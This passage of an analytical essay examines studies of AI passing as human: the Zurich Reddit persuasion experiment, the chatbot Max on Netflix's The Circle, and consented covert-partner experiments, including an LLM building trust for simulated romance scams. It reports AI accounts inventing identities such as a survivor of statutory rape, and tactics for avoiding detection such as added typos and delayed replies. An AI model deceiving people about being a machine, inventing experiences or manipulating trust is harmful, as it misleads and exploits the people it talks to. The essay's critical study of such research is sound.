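- In the *personalised* condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another language model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the *community-aligned* condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

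The generic and personalised replies came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In every condition, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model compared them in pairs. The winner of each pair advanced until one reply was left after four rounds. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content. The account then posted it after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and never less than ten.

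The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and excluded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. The table shows the share of comments that earned a delta. The last two columns rank each condition against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" are the users in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

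| Condition | Earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The researchers concluded from these figures that the machines were three to six times as persuasive as people. They never published a full paper, so the evidence for this result is a short abstract with four figures. The university had already issued the lead researcher a formal warning when moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* and other reports.

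### How many comments and accounts

Published counts of the experiment's comments differ. Press reports give 1,783, a figure from the team's own statement, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The Decoder adds that these comments earned 137 deltas. But *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) uses an archive of 1,532 comments that moderators released with Reddit's permission.

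Neither number is directly comparable with the 1,061 in the abstract, because that figure is a post count from when the experiment was still running. The archive also includes comments from five Reddit communities, so the accounts commented outside r/ChangeMyView too. The archive is 251 comments short of the team's total, probably because of deletions. heise online reports that those responsible had deleted their posts, but no source confirms that this explains the gap.

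The number of accounts is easier to reconcile. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) gives 34, of which Reddit removed 21. That leaves 13, the number heise online gives for the whole experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed also mention 34 accounts, though only 33 appear in their data.

The archive's 1,532 comments, with a median length of 226 words, are spread over 1,515 discussions. If the archive is representative, the machines almost never commented twice in the same discussion, so they seldom faced the follow-up questions that an interrogator can ask. The Zurich team's software also avoided posts about recent events, where a model's outdated knowledge might have revealed that it was a machine.

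### Which comparisons were random

The software assigned posts to the three machine conditions at random, so comparisons between those conditions are the experiment's most trustworthy results. Personal details seem to have added little. Personalised replies succeeded in 18.0% of cases and generic ones in 16.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The community-aligned replies did worse than both, by a margin that chance would rarely produce if the groups were about equal in size. This is surprising because their model was trained on comments that had won deltas and was meant to match the forum's style. If the machines had succeeded mainly by sounding like members, this condition should have done best. However, the choice of model could also explain the difference, because this condition used one retrained model and the others used a mixture of three.

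Random assignment does not cover the comparison that made the headlines, between machine and human comments. The researchers assigned no posts to human writers and used comments that members happened to write as their human baseline. Those comments differed from the machines' in more than authorship. Each machine reply had been selected over 15 alternatives, while a member may post the first thing that comes to mind. Members also choose which posts to answer and when. The researchers report that their results held when they adjusted for how soon a comment appeared after the post, but this adjustment removes only one of these differences.

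The comparison with experts partly answers this criticism. People who have earned 30 deltas presumably care about arguing well, and the personalised replies still did better than 98% of them, so careless human comments are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But experts choose their own discussions and seldom write 16 drafts, so the percentile doesn't show how a machine and an expert would compare on the same posts under the same conditions.

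Deleted posts are also a problem. The researchers excluded them, contrary to Alpert and Adams's claim that the study had no controls for them. But this removed 583 of 1,061 posts (55%) after the machines had replied. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would overstate the machines' performance.

This bias has a limit. The published rates imply about 70 deltas among the 478 remaining posts. If none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta, the machines' overall rate would fall from about 15% to just under 7%. The Decoder's totals give a similar rate of 8%, or 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. Both are more than twice the human rate, although deletions may have affected that rate too, and the researchers do not say how they handled deletions in the human data. The machines probably did earn deltas more often than the average human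 comment, but the exact multiple is much less certain.

A better design would randomly assign each post to a machine or a recruited human debater, with similar accounts and the same reply delay. It still would not show whether concealing the machines' identity helped them, because every reply would come from an account presented as a person's.

### What a delta measures

Supporters of field experiments can argue in the delta's favor that posters award it publicly and for their own reasons, without being paid to fill in a questionnaire. But a delta can indicate several kinds of change. *Change My View?* (2026), which studies an older collection of discussions from the same forum, distinguishes full reversals from modified positions and from mere concessions, in which the poster acknowledges a good point without really changing her mind.

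The Zurich abstract includes an example of the weaker kind. A poster argues that schools should pay teachers more for teaching subjects with staff shortages. A commenter replies that this would breed resentment between departments. The poster thanks the commenter for raising factors she had ignored and awards a delta, but does not say she has abandoned the proposal. The researchers counted deltas without grading them and did not ask posters a week later what they believed.

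The rate also depends on how one counts. *I understand your perspective* (2026) found that 7,254 of 864,890 comments on the forum's social and political posts, or 0.8%, contributed to a delta. The Zurich baseline of 2.7% uses a rule that is generous to human commenters. It includes only direct replies to the poster and credits a reply if a delta appears anywhere in the discussion below it. There is clearly no single human success rate, though the two collections also differ in date and subject.

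The setting also limits how far the result generalises. Although it was natural, the people in r/ChangeMyView had said they were willing to hear the other side, which a voter who comes across the same argument under a news story has not done. The experiment is therefore good evidence about that forum but much weaker evidence about election campaigns, which the Zurich researchers list as a possible area of misuse.

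### Who detected the machines, and who replied

If Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts while the experiment was running, the company caught more than half of them. That would count against the researchers' suggestion that networks of such accounts could blend into online communities. But Alpert and Adams say the order of events is unclear, and ask why Reddit would have waited for the moderators to complain if it could detect the accounts earlier.

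Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had detected many of the fake accounts but did not know about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Both statements could be true if Reddit's systems removed the accounts as ordinary fakes. Those systems may have relied on technical traces that forum members can't see, such as how an account was registered. In that case the removals would show little about whether the comments read like human writing. They could still have affected the results, because readers may have been unable to see comments from removed accounts. The Zurich researchers do not mention removals in their abstract.

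Alpert and Adams raise another doubt. They argue that Reddit contains so much machine-generated text that the researchers may have measured how well language models persuade other language models. Jaidka and Ahmed note that forum members had the same worry. The Zurich team reports no check like the one Boshmaf and colleagues made on Facebook. The objection is fair but probably can't explain the whole result. Automated posters would also have awarded deltas to human commenters, which would have raised the baseline too. To produce the gap, automated posters would have to be common and prefer machine-written arguments.

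### What the users' silence shows

The Zurich researchers write that forum users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". They see this as confirming how hard it is to tell human from machine writing. The press repeated the claim, and Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* mentions it shortly before GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in the three-party Turing test.

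Every interrogator in the Turing tests had to give a verdict, while the Zurich researchers didn't ask readers what they believed and recorded only that nobody accused the commenters of being machines. A reader who suspected a machine could have scrolled past or privately reported the comment to a moderator. The researchers also don't say how often users accuse human commenters of being machines. If such accusations are rare on the forum, their absence over four months is weak evidence that readers took the comments for human.

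A short survey after the experiment would have helped. The researchers could have shown users several human and machine replies to their own posts and asked which they had taken for human at the time. Users would have remembered imperfectly, but the researchers could at least have compared the answers about machine replies with those about human ones.

### What the machines wrote

The released comments show how the Zurich team's machines argued, which the team's figures do not. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that presented itself as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

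Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common such claims were by having a language model label every comment in the archive for two features. *Identity adoption* means the writer claims an identity in the first person, such as lawyer, immigrant or trauma survivor. *Identity targeting* means the comment refers to characteristics of the person it addresses, such as race, religion or politics. They found adoption in 43% of the comments, targeting in 46%, and at least one of the two in 67%.

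The adoption figure matters more for the comparison with people. A language model has no profession or childhood, so any claim it made to have one was false. The machines could invent a relevant personal experience to support any argument, while an honest member could cite only her own. Some of the machines' apparent advantage may therefore come from invented experiences, which a dishonest human could also have used.

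The figure for targeting probably overstates what it is meant to measure. In the examples Jaidka and Ahmed print, the model counted one comment that mentions teenagers in general and another that mentions American tourists, though neither seems to describe the person addressed. The researchers reviewed 100 cases of identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they checked other labels more thoroughly.

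The machine comments also differed in style from human ones. Three quarters of them cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments do neither, and that those claiming some authority rely more on experience than on sources. The machines disagreed with the poster in 93% of comments and agreed or conceded something in 73%, whereas people disagreed about as often as they agreed or conceded something.

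The human figures come from other discussions, possibly about other subjects. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison of human and machine comments from the same threads is still needed. The forum's rules may also explain some of the contrast. They require direct replies to challenge the poster's view, and the machines mostly replied directly to the poster, so a high rate of disagreement is unsurprising.

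Their largest difficulty is that the released archive does not identify which condition or model produced each comment. They therefore cannot test whether the machines referred to a poster's identity more often when given a profile of that poster, whether one of the three models invented most of the identities, or whether the judging model favoured drafts that contained invented identities.

The Decoder suggests that invented identities were part of the personalised condition, but they must also have appeared in at least one other condition, unless the archive is badly unbalanced or the labels are badly wrong. Random assignment should have put only about a third of the comments in the personalised condition, yet 43% of all comments adopted an identity. The use of invented identities in other conditions might help explain why the generic replies did almost as well as the personalised ones.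 To find out, researchers would have to forbid invented identities in a random half of the replies and see whether the number of deltas fell.

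## A chatbot among the players of a reality show

Unlike the machine accounts on Reddit, a chatbot in the sixth season of the Netflix reality show *The Circle* spent several days in contact with the same eight people. They then had to say which player they thought was artificial, and none of them named the chatbot. Although the season lacked the random assignment of a strict experiment, it can be read as one to see how much a single unscripted case can establish.

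### How the game works

The production company Studio Lambert filmed the season in Atlanta in 2023, and Netflix released it between 17 April and 8 May 2024. The players live in separate apartments in one building and communicate only through an app built for the show, using text messages, profiles and photographs. They don't meet during the game, except that an eliminated player may visit one other person before leaving. From time to time they rank one another. The two players with the best average rank usually become "influencers" and decide whom to *block*, or eliminate. The player with the best rank in the final vote wins $100,000.

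Players can present themselves however they like, and they expect to meet a few *catfish*, people who take on another identity online. In this season, Brandon Baker, a nursing assistant, played as his friend Olivia, and Caress Russell, a motivational speaker, played as her younger brother Paul.

The app may also hide clues. The show's creator, Tim Harcourt, said in an interview quoted by Vice that players speak their messages aloud and a producer types them. If the sixth season worked the same way, players never saw how the others typed or spelled. This would have helped a chatbot, since people's spelling mistakes can give them away as human.

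### How the producers made Max

The fullest account of the chatbot is an interview on Netflix's website with Niall O'Driscoll, the Studio Lambert executive who helped create it. His team tried several chat platforms and drew on internet material up to 2021 and on the show's earlier seasons. They asked the chatbot to invent a profile for a contestant and told it that its aim was to be popular. Max was one of several characters it produced. O'Driscoll then interviewed it as he would any contestant, asking about its family, its schooldays and any trouble it had got into on social media. The crew also held a practice game with stand-ins, and afterwards the showrunner, Susan House, found its speech surprisingly real.

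Max's profile described a 26-year-old veterinary intern from the Midwest who lived in Pismo Beach, California, with a dog called Pippa. The photographs showed Griffin James, a stand-up comedian from Los Angeles who had agreed to be Max's face. The producers had considered generating a picture but chose a real man to avoid suspicion. They therefore supplied an important part of the disguise themselves.

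Producers also handled every conversation. O'Driscoll told The Daily Beast that they entered each incoming message into the chatbot and asked how it would reply. When Max's language became flat or dated (it used the word "rad"), they reminded the chatbot that it was 26 and belonged to Generation Z. When it declined to join an all-male alliance because this would discriminate against women, they pressed it to reconsider, but it kept giving the same answer. In *How the Post Team of Netflix’s Reality Competition Series ‘The Circle’ Pushed*, Jeremy Walters, the season's lead picture editor, told Doidge that the production had to choose how much freedom to give the AI and set "certain parameters" for it.

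This is hard to reconcile with the promise in *Open Private Chat*, Netflix's guide to the season, that Max will act "without the interference of producers" (Delbyck, 2025). The promise may mean only that nobody rewrote Max's replies, which would be consistent with O'Driscoll's account. But the producers haven't published their prompts or a log of the conversations, and they haven't said whether they ever asked for several replies and chose the best, as the Zurich team's software did on Reddit.

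They also haven't named the model. In a promotional video from Netflix, Max introduces itself as an open-source chatbot. The Escapist's *The Circle Fans Shed Doubt on AI Contestant's True Nature* (2024) reports that some viewers didn't believe this. One argued that the producers must have used a proprietary model or undisclosed advanced techniques. Others thought an actor was reading Max's lines, although The Daily Beast describes the voice as AI-generated. The voice doesn't affect the players' judgments, because they only read text, but nobody can repeat the test without knowing which model was used.

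It is also unclear whether the producers told the chatbot to hide what it was. O'Driscoll says it wasn't really catfishing, because it was playing "what it believed was an actual player". Yet when Netflix interviewed the chatbot, Max, it gave its main goal as passing for a genuine participant. That answer can't settle the matter, because a language model's later explanation is newly generated text that may not match its original instructions.

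### From arrival to exit

Seven people began the game. After their first ranking, the top two players each chose a newcomer from a pair of profiles. Brandon, playing as Olivia, picked Quori-Tyler Bullock, a former professional basketball dancer. Lauren LaChant, a former video game streamer, picked Max over a man called Simon and said that Max seemed real.

Max and Lauren soon became allies. She described their friendship with the hashtag #BippityBoppityBesties, which O'Driscoll expected to confuse the chatbot. When he asked about it later, the chatbot correctly explained the reference to *Cinderella*, and Max repeated the joke in other chats with her. Max handled her flirting less well. O'Driscoll told The Daily Beast that the chatbot couldn't choose between playing along and acting like a brother.

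At the end of the second episode, the players learned through the app that one of them was an AI. This was only the second day of the game, so Max had spent little time among players who had not been warned. On the third day, the players had to tell a joke, interpret a meme and solve a problem, then rank one another from most to least human. Myles Reed, an AI engineer, was ranked most human and won the right to block the player he believed was the machine.

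The show did not publish the other positions, so nobody outside the production knows how human the players thought Max was. The producers say popularity was the only aim they gave the chatbot, but no vote measured it. The players held their first popularity vote before Max arrived and their next one after it had left.

Max made some mistakes. When the players had to share a photograph from the day they felt most alive, Max chose one of a blank-faced man in sunglasses with cows behind him. According to Creative Collaboration's *‘The Circle’ Season 6’s AI contestant is a grim reminder* (2024), Myles said "the most alive thing about this photo are the cows". Myles later opened a group chat with Max and "Paul", hoping Max would help him question Paul. Max wished him luck with a joke and left. Yardbarker's *Who Will Win ‘The Circle’ Season 6?* notes that both incidents puzzled Myles, but he still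 suspected other people more.

Before Myles made his decision, the other players each said whom they suspected, according to Netflix Life's *The Circle season 6 episodes 1-4 recap*. The table also shows Myles's choice.

| Suspect | Who it really was | Accusers |
|---|---|---|
| Steffi | Steffi Hill, playing as herself | Caress, Cassie, Kyle, Quori-Tyler, Myles and the chatbot |
| Kyle | Kyle Fuller, playing as himself but hiding his marriage | Brandon and Steffi |
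| Paul | Caress, playing as her brother | Lauren |
| Max | The chatbot | Nobody |

Players suspected Steffi because she knew so much about horoscopes. She was a professional astrologer but had not planned to tell them. Lauren suspected Paul because he had written a good rap, and she had once seen an AI write an impressive song. The players took unusual skill or knowledge as a sign of a machine, as a judge in the first Loebner contest had done. Max, by contrast, was so bland that players had little to notice.

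Myles went to Steffi's apartment and found that she was human. Sportskeeda (2024) reports that he told her he had no idea who the AI was, but that their chat had felt like a machine forcing a conversation. The next day, Max appeared on the players' screens and identified itself as the AI. In Sportskeeda's *The Circle season 6 episodes 5*, Kyle says he would never have guessed. Max then left the game. Creative Collaboration complains that the show did not explain why, or whether the producers had made the decision. Because Max left, nobody can know whether the players would have found it on a second or third attempt.

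Steffi later claimed that she had suspected Max from the beginning and had warned Myles when he came to her door, according to Sportskeeda's *I was onto Max!* (2024). By then she knew that Max was the chatbot, and during the game she had named Kyle instead. But her claim may be partly true, because she had also listed Max among the players she thought were catfish. She may have sensed that the profile was false and assumed that a person was behind it. Interrogators in a Turing test do not have to tell machines apart from people using false profiles.

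### How much the accusations show

TVLine's *The Circle's AI Contestant Is Giving Us A Fascinating Glimpse* asks how anyone could spot the machine if an AI engineer could not. The accusations are weaker evidence than this suggests. Each of the eight people had eight other players to choose from. If all of them had guessed at random, without influencing one another, the chance that nobody would name Max is

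(7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34

Eight people guessing at random would therefore all have missed Max about a third of the time. Five of the eight human players also escaped accusation, including Quori-Tyler, who had joined at the same time as Max, so the vote doesn't show that Max seemed more human than those five.

It does suggest that Max was not easy to spot. If each person had a 50% chance of naming the chatbot, all eight would miss it in only one game out of 256. But that calculation also assumes that their answers were independent, and the players had spent days discussing their suspicions. The chatbot joined in those discussions, and after watching the episodes, Steffi complained that Max had campaigned against her. A machine witness in a Turing test can defend itself but has no opportunity to organise a vote against someone else.

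The players also had reasons to accuse someone they believed was human. Blocking a rival improves everyone else's chance of winning the money, and Steffi thought Myles had acted strategically. Myles denied knowing that she was human and said he had expected the others to hold a wrong choice against him because of his job. His decision probably reflected what he believed, at least in part, but the show has no separate measure of his belief.

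### What a researcher would need

To measure Max's success, a researcher would first need a human newcomer to use Max's profile and photographs half the time, so that any difference in the players' response came from the messages. The season had no such comparison. Lauren chose Max over Simon based on their profiles, before either had sent a message, and the dog in Max's profile may have been the reason.

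The researcher would also repeat the game with new players. The practice game came closest to a repeat, but the producers have published only a few remarks about it. *Alert! The Circle Is Opening Up a Chat for Season 7* (Delbyck, 2024), which announced the seventh season, describes the AI as the previous season's twist and promises other surprises.

Viewers have only the edited episodes. A full transcript would show how much Max wrote and answer several other remaining questions. Julie Antepli, one of more than 30 editors who cut hundreds of hours of footage within days, told Doidge that they sometimes removed messages or changed their order to suit the story, but she insists that every reaction was real. The editors could still have left out moments when players suspected Max, which would have made the final surprise more effective. Walters adds that Max was "just a shot of a box", so the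 editors used music and other players' reactions to give it character. Viewers may therefore have found Max more engaging than the players did.

Nobody independent of the production oversaw the test. Studio Lambert made the chatbot, chose the players and decided when to warn them, while Netflix executives watched footage on set and gave notes on the story. Both companies benefited from a convincing AI contestant. Their account may still be true, and the main events would be hard to invent because eight contestants took part and could contradict a false version. Claims about how little the producers helped Max are much harder to check.

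Despite these faults, the season had features that the controlled games lack. Interrogators in the five-minute and 15-minute games talked to strangers they would never need again. The players in *The Circle* had days to form alliances, and Lauren was disappointed to lose both Max and Steffi. They were also competing for a large prize, although it rewarded popularity and paid nothing directly for finding the machine. Even over several days, each player may have talked to Max fairly little, since she had to divide her time among eight others.

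The same players were also unwarned at first and warned later, which rules out the explanation that Max survived because nobody knew to look for a chatbot. The effect of the warning cannot be measured, though, because nobody recorded the players' suspicions beforehand and they had more messages to judge by afterwards. Controlled experiments can compare warned and unwarned judges directly.

### Proof from a single case

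A single case can refute a general claim. If one chatbot lasted several days among people who knew that one of the group was a machine, it would disprove the claim that no chatbot could. This argument needs no random assignment or large sample, but the case must be genuine.

If the producers' account is accurate, *The Circle* meets this requirement for the fairly narrow claim that a language model can avoid being identified by eight people for several days, including about two days after a warning, when staff relay and guide its messages and a real man lets it use his face. If the staff secretly wrote some of the messages, the season shows only that people and a chatbot working together can avoid being identified.

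One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%, so it gives almost no information about how often such an attempt would work. Even this range assumes the attempt was typical. The producers had chosen the character from several options and tested the chatbot in advance, and they might have dropped the idea if the practice game had gone badly.

The reasons for the success are equally uncertain. The chatbot's replies, the dog, the comedian's face and the producers' reminders may all have helped. Max may also have been lucky to play against an astrologer whom others found more suspicious. These factors were all present in the same game, and no second game left any of them out, so their effects cannot be separated.

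## The case for hiding a machine inside a consented experiment

The cast of *The Circle* had agreed to appear on a reality show but at first did not know that one of the players was a chatbot. Researchers who run covert-partner experiments create the same situation.

Unlike a Turing test, this design doesn't warn participants that they may meet a machine, but the researchers can still decide at random who meets one. It also improves on the covert experiment on Reddit because the participants have agreed to be studied and the researchers can ask them at the end what they believed.

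### Three people in a chat, or fewer

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study teamwork. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific in August and September 2025 and analysed results from 905 of them. Each participant joined a three-member text chat under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The other two members were two people, a person and an AI, or two AIs.

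Each group spent ten minutes on one of three tasks. Some ranked salvaged items by their usefulness after a plane crash in a winter forest. Others discussed whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and the rest invented a film plot. Participants also did the task alone before and after the chat, so the researchers could measure whether they improved.

The researchers gave every AI one of two personas. Supportive AIs praised ideas and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned what others proposed. The software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and gave each AI a 50% chance of posting. It also stopped any AI from posting more than three messages in a row.

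Participants thought they were in a study of online collaboration, and nobody told them that a teammate might be artificial. After the chat, they rated their team in questionnaires. The researchers waited until these were complete to ask whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option, so the question could not influence the ratings. They then explained the deception in a debriefing, and no participant complained.

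### How well participants recognised the machines

Participants were slightly more likely to answer "AI" for an AI than for a person.

| Teammate | Answered "AI" | Answered "human" | Answered "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (855 answers) | 30.8% | 52.4% | 16.8% |
| Human (887 answers) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

If every answer other than "AI" counts as not saying "machine", these rates give a d′ of about 0.1, so participants as a group could hardly tell machines from humans. Neither the task nor the make-up of the group made a reliable difference.

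Yan and colleagues measured detection with an index of their own, the *Balanced Detection Index*. It adds the share of AIs that a participant identified to the share of humans she identified, then subtracts one. Because each participant judged only two teammates, the researchers also adjusted the fractions to avoid dividing by zero:

index = (AIs identified + 0.5) / (AI teammates + 1) + (humans identified + 0.5) / (human teammates + 1) − 1

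They treat a score of zero as chance. Without the adjustment, the overall rates in the table give 0.308 + 0.558 − 1 = −0.13, which looks worse than guessing. But the index counts "not sure" as an error, so admitting doubt lowers the score. Leaving out those answers gives about +0.04.

The index is less useful for comparing individuals. In an all-human group there is no AI to find, so a participant's score depends only on how often she answers "human", while in a group with two AIs it depends only on how often she answers "AI". Someone who suspects everybody gets the lowest possible score in the first group and the highest in the second, although her skill is the same. About 60% of the participants were in these two kinds of group, and for them the index mixes up skill and suspicion, which d′ is supposed to prevent.

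### What the personas changed

The researchers looked mainly at two outcomes, *psychological safety* and *discussion quality*. Psychological safety is the feeling that one can take risks or admit mistakes in a team without suffering for it, and participants rated it in a standard questionnaire. Two raters, who did not know which groups included AIs, scored the chats for discussion quality, based on how well members shared ideas, engaged with one another and made progress.

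The table compares groups that included AIs with all-human groups doing the same task. The differences are in standard deviations and come from the averages Yan and colleagues estimated for each kind of group.

| AI teammates | Outcome | Film plot | Car dilemma | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contrarian | Safety | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Two contrarian | Safety | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
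| One supportive | Safety | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| One contrarian | Quality | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Two contrarian | Quality | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| One supportive | Quality | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |

The article's main text presents the figures from the film-plot task as its main results and concludes that contrarian AIs consistently harmed both safety and quality. The other tasks support this conclusion less well. A single contrarian AI had almost no effect on safety in the car dilemma and almost none on quality in the survival task. Two contrarian AIs lowered both safety and quality in every task. A supportive AI raised discussion quality in every task, but supportive AIs had no reliable effect on safety.

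In the survival task, a contrarian AI teammate even seems to have helped. Participants who worked with one person and one contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than participants in all-human groups. The task has an expert solution, and a critical teammate may have made people reconsider a wrong answer.

The quality ratings are weaker evidence that the AIs influenced people than they appear, because the raters scored whole conversations, including the AIs' own messages. The scale gives low marks when members dismiss ideas and high marks when they build on them, which is roughly what the researchers had told the two kinds of AI to do. A supportive AI could therefore raise a group's score through its own messages, even if it didn't change what the humans wrote.

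Participants gave the safety ratings themselves, so the ratings avoid this problem, but they may just be accurate descriptions of an unpleasant teammate. Yan and colleagues say both personas were constructive, yet they instructed the contrarian AIs to be blunt and dismissive and sometimes to seem annoyed or indifferent. The lower ratings may reflect rudeness more than disagreement. A person who behaved the same way might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no human contrarian for comparison.

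The researchers also excluded 67 people who had written only a few short messages. If contrarian teammates had discouraged some of them from writing, the exclusion removed people the AI had strongly affected.

### Did influence and awareness come apart?

Yan and colleagues argue that the AIs influenced people who were unaware of them, and call this gap between influence and awareness a *social blindspot*. Participants rarely recognised the AIs, yet the personas changed how the teams worked. The main effects remained when the researchers accounted for each participant's detection score.

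The first part of this argument is sound. Most participants who met an AI did not identify it, and because assignment was random, the personas probably caused the differences between groups. A machine's behaviour can evidently affect people who don't recognise it as a machine. This is not very surprising, since dismissive messages can discourage readers whoever they think wrote them.

The statistical adjustment adds less, because the detection score partly measures suspicion. The scores also seem to have mattered for safety and satisfaction, where the persona effects varied with them by more than chance would explain. Yan and colleagues nevertheless report that supportive AIs did better than contrarian ones among both good and poor detectors. Their appendix makes this hard to check. For satisfaction, it gives the same difference, 43.08, for different tasks and levels of detection, and a difference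 that large is impossible on a scale of standard deviations. In places it also describes the detection index as a measure of depression, probably because the index's abbreviation, BDI, is better known as the abbreviation for the Beck Depression Inventory.

The experiment had no group in which the same AIs were labelled, so it can't show that hiding them made them more influential. A labelled AI might have been just as discouraging.

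### A week with two partners

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied *romance-baiting scams*. In this kind of fraud, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text message, often for weeks, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment site. The researchers had interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations and concluded that most of the work is scripted conversation. They wanted to know whether a language model could do the trust-building part, and they extended the design to a week because few people form a strong attachment in ten minutes.

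The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would talk to two people, but one of the two was a language model. Participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with both partners for seven days and were asked to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. The human partners worked at the first author's university and had six hours of training. Like the model, they played invented characters and followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

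Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the machine's messages, and GPT-4o summarised earlier conversations so the machine could refer back to them. Other software split long replies into several messages, added typing errors and delayed the answers. It could restart a conversation that had gone quiet, and took the machine offline overnight.

At the end of the week, the 22 participants who had finished reported more trust in the model than in the human. The difference in the overall score, an average of several questionnaires, was significant (P = 0.007). It was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. They also rated the model as more reliable, but chance could explain that difference.

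On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). The same 22 people received both requests, so the appropriate test counts only those who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people remain, all of whom agreed only to the model's request, and P is about 0.03. If one of the four refused the model, P rises to about 0.07. The difference is large, but in a sample this small, one person's choice can determine whether it is statistically significant.

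The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The researchers could have avoided this problem by having each partner recommend each app to half the participants.

The trust scores do not depend on the apps, but dropouts may have skewed them. Of the 32 people who started the main study, ten left early. Gressel and colleagues say that they lacked time or interest and that none left because of harm. But a participant might lose interest because her partners are dull, so those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than most people would.

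The human partners were also beginners. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked the months of practice of real scammers and the desperation of those forced to do the work. The model beat university employees who had two days' training, but it might not beat an experienced fraudster. Its advantage may have come largely from its attentiveness. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one praised it as a very good listener.

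Some participants briefly doubted that the model was human, usually because it knew so much. Unusual knowledge had also raised suspicion in the Turing tests and on *The Circle*, but here participants had no warning that a machine might be present.

### Telling everyone that a machine may be present

Researchers can also ask participants to accept the possibility of a hidden machine before they begin. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, did this with 221 students on a marketing course, who discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days. Three threads had only human members, three included ordinary AI agents, and three included agents with personas based on the writing of real Reddit users. The agents' posts looked like everyone else's and carried no labels, but the consent form told all the students, including those in the human-only threads,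 that AI might take part.

Students knew that some accounts might be machines but not which ones, so the concealment was only partial. Afterwards, 61% of those in human-only threads thought that somebody in their discussion was an AI, compared with 66% in threads with ordinary agents and 64% in threads with persona agents. Students evidently could not tell which kind of thread they were in. They were not asked which accounts they suspected, so the results don't show whether those who believed there was an AI had suspected the right account.

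The agents changed the discussions. In the human-only threads, 63% of students got no reply to anything they posted, compared with 27% and 21% in the threads with AI. Many of the extra replies came from the agents themselves. The students' own posts also covered a wider range of ideas when agents were present, measured by how similar the posts were in meaning.

This second result needs more evidence. People in the same thread respond to one another, so a single unusual post can redirect a whole discussion, and there were only three threads of each kind. The software also assigned each new student to the thread with the fewest members rather than at random. This kept the numbers even, but time of arrival may have affected who ended up where.

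### Why consent matters after the Reddit experiment

People in all these studies could choose whether to take part in research. Users of r/ChangeMyView could not, and many objections to the Zurich experiment were about this.

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich had reviewed the project in April 2024. According to a university spokesperson, the committee warned that the experiment would be exceptionally difficult to justify and advised the researchers to explain their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's own rules required members to disclose AI-generated comments. The committee's opinion was not binding. The moderators said the researchers had first planned to use arguments based on general values, then switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

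The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university had warned the lead researcher, but it replied that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Ben Lee of Reddit called the experiment morally and legally wrong when he announced legal demands, and the team later decided not to publish. The university also said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

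The researchers defended the study by saying that they had screened every comment and that they could not have run it openly. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule on AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators answered that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using posts from the same forum, without experimenting on unsuspecting members.

OpenAI's approach could show how evaluators rated a model's arguments, but not whether an argument would change the mind of a person who had posted her own opinion on the forum. To answer that question, the researchers needed a covert experiment in a live discussion. This doesn't mean the answer was worth experimenting on people without their permission, and the researchers had a strong interest in deciding that it was.

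### When researchers may deceive participants

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception when a study has significant expected value and no honest alternative would work. Researchers may not deceive participants about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably as soon as participants finish, and let them withdraw their data.

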